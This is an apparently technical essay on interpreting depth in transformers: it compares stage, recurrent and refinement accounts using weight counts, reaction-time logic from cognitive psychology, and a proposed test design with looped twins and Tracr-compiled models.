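Counting weights makes the requirement precise. Take a transformer with 24 layers and vectors of d = 1,024 numbers. In the usual layout, each layer has four d × d matrices for attention and two larger ones for the MLP, d × 4d and 4d × d. Each layer therefore has 12d² weights, or about 12.6 million, and the whole stack has 302 million, excluding the embeddings. Three shared layers, each run eight times, have 37.7 million weights, or 12.5 per cent of the original number.

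Strictly identical repetitions may be too much to ask, since shared layers have often worked better with a few settings of their own. Low-rank corrections allow for this. A correction of rank r to a matrix with m rows and n columns takes r(m + n) numbers, so correcting all six matrices in a layer takes

r(4 × 2d + 2 × 5d) = 18rd

At rank 8, this is 147,456 numbers per layer and 3.5 million for all 24 layers. The table shows how the total grows with the rank.

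| Rank of corrections | Corrections (millions) | Total with three shared blocks (millions) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.7 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 3.5 | 41.3 | 13.7% |
| 64 | 28.3 | 66.1 | 21.9% |
| 256 | 113.2 | 151.0 | 50.0% |
| 1,024 | 453.0 | 490.7 | 162.5% |

At rank 1,024, the corrections can turn the shared matrices into any others, so the copy can be exact. But it is then the layer-counter rule again, with more parameters than the original. Since the lowest achievable error always reaches zero at full rank, the test is how quickly it falls as the rank increases. The first few ranks should remove most of the error if the layers share an operation and differ only in small adjustments, but the error should fall slowly if they compute unrelated functions. For comparison, if two square weight matrices of this size differed by independent random numbers, the best rank-8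 correction would remove only about 3 per cent of the squared difference.

The error should refer to what each layer adds, because most of the stream simply carries over from one layer to the next. Write g(l) for the original layer's contribution and ĝ(l) for the copy's, with the copy running on its own states. A suitable measure is

error = Σ ‖ĝ(l) − g(l)‖² / Σ ‖g(l)‖²

A perfect copy scores 0, and a copy that adds nothing scores 1. If researchers compared whole states instead, even a copy that adds nothing could score well.

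The choice of which layers share a block needs a separate comparison. Jacobs and colleagues tested this choice on a small vision transformer that correctly classified 90.7 per cent of the images in CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes). They trained copies with segments chosen by their similarity method and copies with ten random partitions. The chosen segments often did better by more than one standard deviation. This is only modest support for the chosen boundaries, because about one random partition in six would also exceed that threshold if the scores followed a bell curve.

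### Several explanations can fit one network

More than one copy may be simple and accurate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in networks small enough for them to list all the candidates. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right output on their own, and then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

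They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activity with what it was on a different input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms they tried passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different assignments of neurons. So a successful intervention doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

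The problem got worse in larger networks, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Méloux's team acknowledges that these networks differ drastically from language models, but argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey of the field, lists the problem as an open challenge, along with the lack of accepted measures for how faithful an explanation is.

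For the accounts of depth, then, a good stage description and a good recurrent copy of the same network don't count against each other. Each shows only that its account fits, and choosing between the accounts requires a result that they predict differently. The finding about several gates also suggests testing a model on many kinds of text, since each additional task further constrains the explanation.

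Méloux and colleagues point out that whether an explanation is unique may not matter if the goal is only to predict or control a network. An engineer who wants a smaller model can use a recurrent copy whether or not the original is recurrent. Whether the original is recurrent does matter to someone who wants to know which layers are safe to change, or what a change will do.

### Stages inferred from reaction times

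In the 1860s, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed people on tasks with and without an extra decision and took the difference as the duration of that decision. His method assumes that adding a step leaves the other steps unchanged. Researchers make the same assumption when they delete a layer and treat the resulting damage as the layer's contribution.

Sternberg (1969), in *The Discovery of Processing Stages*, proposed changing the difficulty of the steps instead of removing them. Suppose blurring a picture slows people's responses by 50 milliseconds and making the response more awkward slows them by 100. If the changes affect separate stages that run one after the other, making both should add 150 milliseconds. If it adds 200, they probably affect the same stage.

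Ten years later, McClelland (1979) showed that overlapping processes can produce nearly the same pattern. In his cascade model, all processes run continuously, and each passes on information as it becomes available. Changes to the speed of two different processes should still have additive effects on reaction time, while two changes to the speed of the same process tend to interact.

A chain of three processes illustrates this. Each one moves towards the output of the one before it, at a speed set by a time constant τ:

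dx_i/dt = (x_(i−1) − x_i)/τ_i

If the time constants are 20, 20 and 100 milliseconds, and the person responds when the last process reaches 90 per cent of its final level, the response takes 274.9 milliseconds. Doubling either short time constant raises this to 303.0, and doubling both raises it to 330.6. The two separate increases add up to 56.2 milliseconds, and the joint increase is 55.7. An experimenter would hardly notice the half-millisecond difference and might infer separate stages, although no process finishes before the next one starts.

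Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, accepts that additive effects are evidence for stages but don't prove them. He adds that in every rival model so far, additivity comes from distinct processes that the experimenter can influence separately. These models therefore weaken the evidence that the processes run one after another, but not the evidence that they are distinct. He also describes work with Roberts that distinguished between the models using the variability of reaction times as well as their averages.

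His reply to one rival explanation shows why approximate agreement isn't enough. Stafford and Gurney had claimed that a single process could produce additive effects in the Stroop task, where people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. In their simulation, a conflicting word slowed the response by 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 units at five levels of colour saturation. If the effects were additive, these five numbers would be equal.

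Sternberg also distinguishes a process from a processor. A stage is a process that takes place over a period of time, and a later stage can reuse the processor of an earlier one. For example, a reader may recognise a letter, then use the same processor to reconsider it in light of the rest of the word. Looped transformers that go through several stages on every pass fit this description, so reused weights are not evidence against stages.

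The same logic applies to pairs of layers. In the three-system example, skipping the first two steps together causes a loss greater than the sum of the two separate losses in System A, smaller than the sum in System B, and equal to it in System C. This comparison works only if the measure is additive. Suppose that two layers each add 2 to the gap in logits between the right token and its only rival, giving a gap of 4. The right token then has a probability of 98.2 per cent. With one layer removed, its probability is 88.1 per cent, and with both removed, it is 50 per cent. The joint loss is more than twice the sum of the separate losses, even though the layers are independent. Researchers should therefore look for interactions in the logits or in the residual stream, before the softmax.

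### Comparisons with human processing

When people answer some questions, their processing follows a recognisable order, so a similar order in a network might show how its layers are organised. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) compared human responses with the layers of 18 language models and two vision transformers. Many of the questions had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago instead of Springfield for the capital of Illinois.

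One study used the logit lens after each layer of a language model to calculate the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. It derived two measures from this gap. Change of mind is the wrong answer's largest lead at any layer, minus any lead it still has at the final layer. Time to decision is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead. Both were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, but change of mind was not in tasks on gender stereotypes and logical arguments.

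On capital cities, OLMo 2 13B typically favoured the tempting but wrong answer in its middle layers and the right one later. In every layer, GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the tempting answer and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the right one. Measures taken across the layers often helped predict people's accuracy, response times, typing patterns and mouse movements, even after the regression accounted for the model's final probabilities.

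One operation repeated at every layer can make a model switch from one answer to another, even though the switch looks like two stages. Suppose every layer applies the same contraction, which moves support for the tempting answer half of the remaining distance towards 4 and support for the right answer a tenth of the remaining distance towards 6. Both start at 0. The tempting answer leads by 1.87 after three layers, and the right answer overtakes it at layer 11.

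Hu, Lepori and Franke used summaries of whole trajectories in their comparison with people. They did not match particular layers to moments in human processing, so this comparison was not designed to assign jobs to layers either. A 2025 study by Kuribayashi and colleagues, which they cite, comes closer to such a match. In it, predictions from early layers corresponded better to fast measures of reading, such as how long the eyes rest on a word, and predictions from later layers to a slower brain response called the N400. This pattern supports an analogy between depth and time, but refinement, stages and settling could all produce it.

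Reading times have not identified an architecture either. *Human Sentence Processing* (2020) reports that transformers explained reading times and neural activity better than recurrent networks did. But *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026) reports that a quantity inside Mamba, a recurrent language model, predicts reading times even after accounting for the probability GPT-2 assigns to each word. Both results concern recurrence from one word to the next, so they are even less informative about depth.

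### A combined design

No single test separates all the accounts, so an experiment needs several tests with different weaknesses. The following design combines interventions, controls, networks trained in matched pairs, and models whose internal program is known.

#### Interventions predicted in advance

The researchers first fit a recurrent copy to undisturbed runs of the original transformer, within a fixed budget such as 13.7 per cent of the original's weights. They then skip, repeat or replace the same steps in both networks. The copy was not trained on these altered runs, so its responses are predictions. If its responses predict the damage to the original no better than a simple rule based on the length of each layer's contribution, the copy matches the states without capturing how the layers respond to them.

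Other interventions test the accounts without a copy. The researchers choose the layers and the thresholds before they see the results.

| Test | Result | Account it would refute |
|---|---|---|
| Run one supposed stage before the stage that it depends on | Predictions hardly change | Stage account |
| Replace a layer with another from the same supposed recurrent segment | As much damage as deleting the layer, where deletion does clear damage | Depth recurrence |
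| Add small disturbances in many directions, at all tokens | Typical differences don't shrink by the last layer, even as a share of the stream | Settling |
| Score each layer's trained-lens prediction against the token that actually came next | No improvement across most layers, then a sudden jump | Iterative refinement |
| Disturb a running estimate halfway through the stack | Later layers add what they would have added anyway | Refinement that corrects errors |

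The opposite results would not prove the accounts. Heavy damage after moving a stage, for example, may mean only that the next layer received an unfamiliar state. Researchers can check this by inserting a linear map at the join, fitted to make the states resemble those the next layer normally receives. If this restores the predictions, the layers had mostly kept the information but in a different form. The map could do some useful computation itself, so researchers should also insert one after a deletion to see how much it can restore without the missing layers.

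#### Untrained and norm-matched controls

An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much apparent structure exists before training. This control is essential for recurrent copies because Jacobs and colleagues could reproduce an untrained network's states better than a trained one's. Random layers may make smaller changes to the stream, so researchers should rescale them until each adds a vector of the same average length as its trained counterpart does. For both networks, they can then plot the recurrent copy's error against the rank of its corrections. If the trained network's error falls no faster, that would refute the claim that training made the layers share an operation, but the architecture alone could still make them similar.

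Testing for recovery from a disturbance requires a different control, because the stream's growth can look like recovery. The researchers record what every layer adds on an undisturbed run, then disturb the state and add the recorded contributions instead of running the layers. The layers cannot respond to the disturbance in this replay, and both runs receive the same additions, so the difference between the runs keeps its original length until the end.

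Running the real layers on the same disturbed state shows how their responses affect the difference between it and the undisturbed state. If that difference starts at length 10 and ends at 4, the layers have removed 60 per cent of it. If it ends at 10 or more while the angle between the states shrinks, the angle is smaller because the states have grown longer, which would refute the claim that the layers actively return the state to its path.

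#### Looped and unlooped twins

Using the dimensions from the budget example, the researchers can train three networks on the same data in the same order:

- an ordinary network with 24 separate layers
- three shared blocks that each run eight times
- the same three blocks with rank-8 corrections for each step

All three designs use nearly the same amount of computation. Each needs several training runs from different random starting weights to show how much the test results vary between networks of the same design.

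The looped network without corrections can be used to check the tests, because it is known to be recurrent. Swapping two repetitions of the same block must leave its output exactly unchanged. If a test of interchangeable layers does not detect recurrence in this network, a negative result for the ordinary network is little evidence against recurrence there.

If the corrected loop reaches the same loss as the ordinary network but the ordinary network fails the layer-replacement test, depth recurrence would be refuted as a description of the ordinary network, even though a mostly recurrent network can do the same task. If the ordinary network passes as clearly as the loops do, the claim that every layer has its own job would be refuted, but the three segments could still be stages.

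Another twin, with one block run 24 times, can test whether the phases require layers with different weights. If its attention patterns or lens predictions go through the same phases as the ordinary network's, those phases are not evidence that the ordinary network uses separate weights for separate jobs. Looped models that differ only in spectral radius, like those of Blayney and colleagues, can provide a similar check on the disturbance test for settling. The test should detect contraction in a model built to be stable, but not in one whose state keeps growing.

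#### Models compiled from known programs

We know the architecture of trained twins, but we can't be sure what program they learned. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, produces models whose program is known. It translates programs written in a small language called RASP into transformer weights, without any training.

The researchers need compiled models of at least three kinds. One program could count how often each word occurs and then sort the words by count, steps that must happen in that order. Another could repeat one operation, passing a marker one token to the right at every step. A third could compute several unrelated facts about the text, each in a separate layer. Someone who does not know which program is in which model then applies the tests.

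Tracr gives each intermediate result its own part of the residual stream, so in the recurrent examples, a step that repeats in the program can become layers that read and write in different places. These layers aren't recurrent if recurrence means that every layer adds the same function of the state. To meet that definition, the researchers would have to adapt the compiler so that each repetition overwrites the same part of the stream.

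A wrong answer on a compiled model is evidence against the test, not against any account. If the tests call 4 of 40 non-recurrent models recurrent, the estimated false-positive rate is 10 per cent. If they call none of the 40 recurrent, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Many of a test's positive results can be wrong even when its error rate looks small. Suppose 20 out of 100 trained networks are recurrent, and a test detects 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. The test would flag 18 networks correctly and 8 incorrectly, so almost a third of its positive results would be wrong.

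The error rate is probably higher for trained networks than for compiled ones, because Tracr keeps intermediate results separate, whereas trained networks may store many features in overlapping directions and have backup components that hide the effect of a deletion. The researchers could make the compiled models more realistic by rotating the residual stream, adding redundant components, or training the models further while checking that they still follow the original program. Rerunning the tests after each change would show which ones stop working. The looped twins, whose weights come from training, would provide a second estimate of the error rate.
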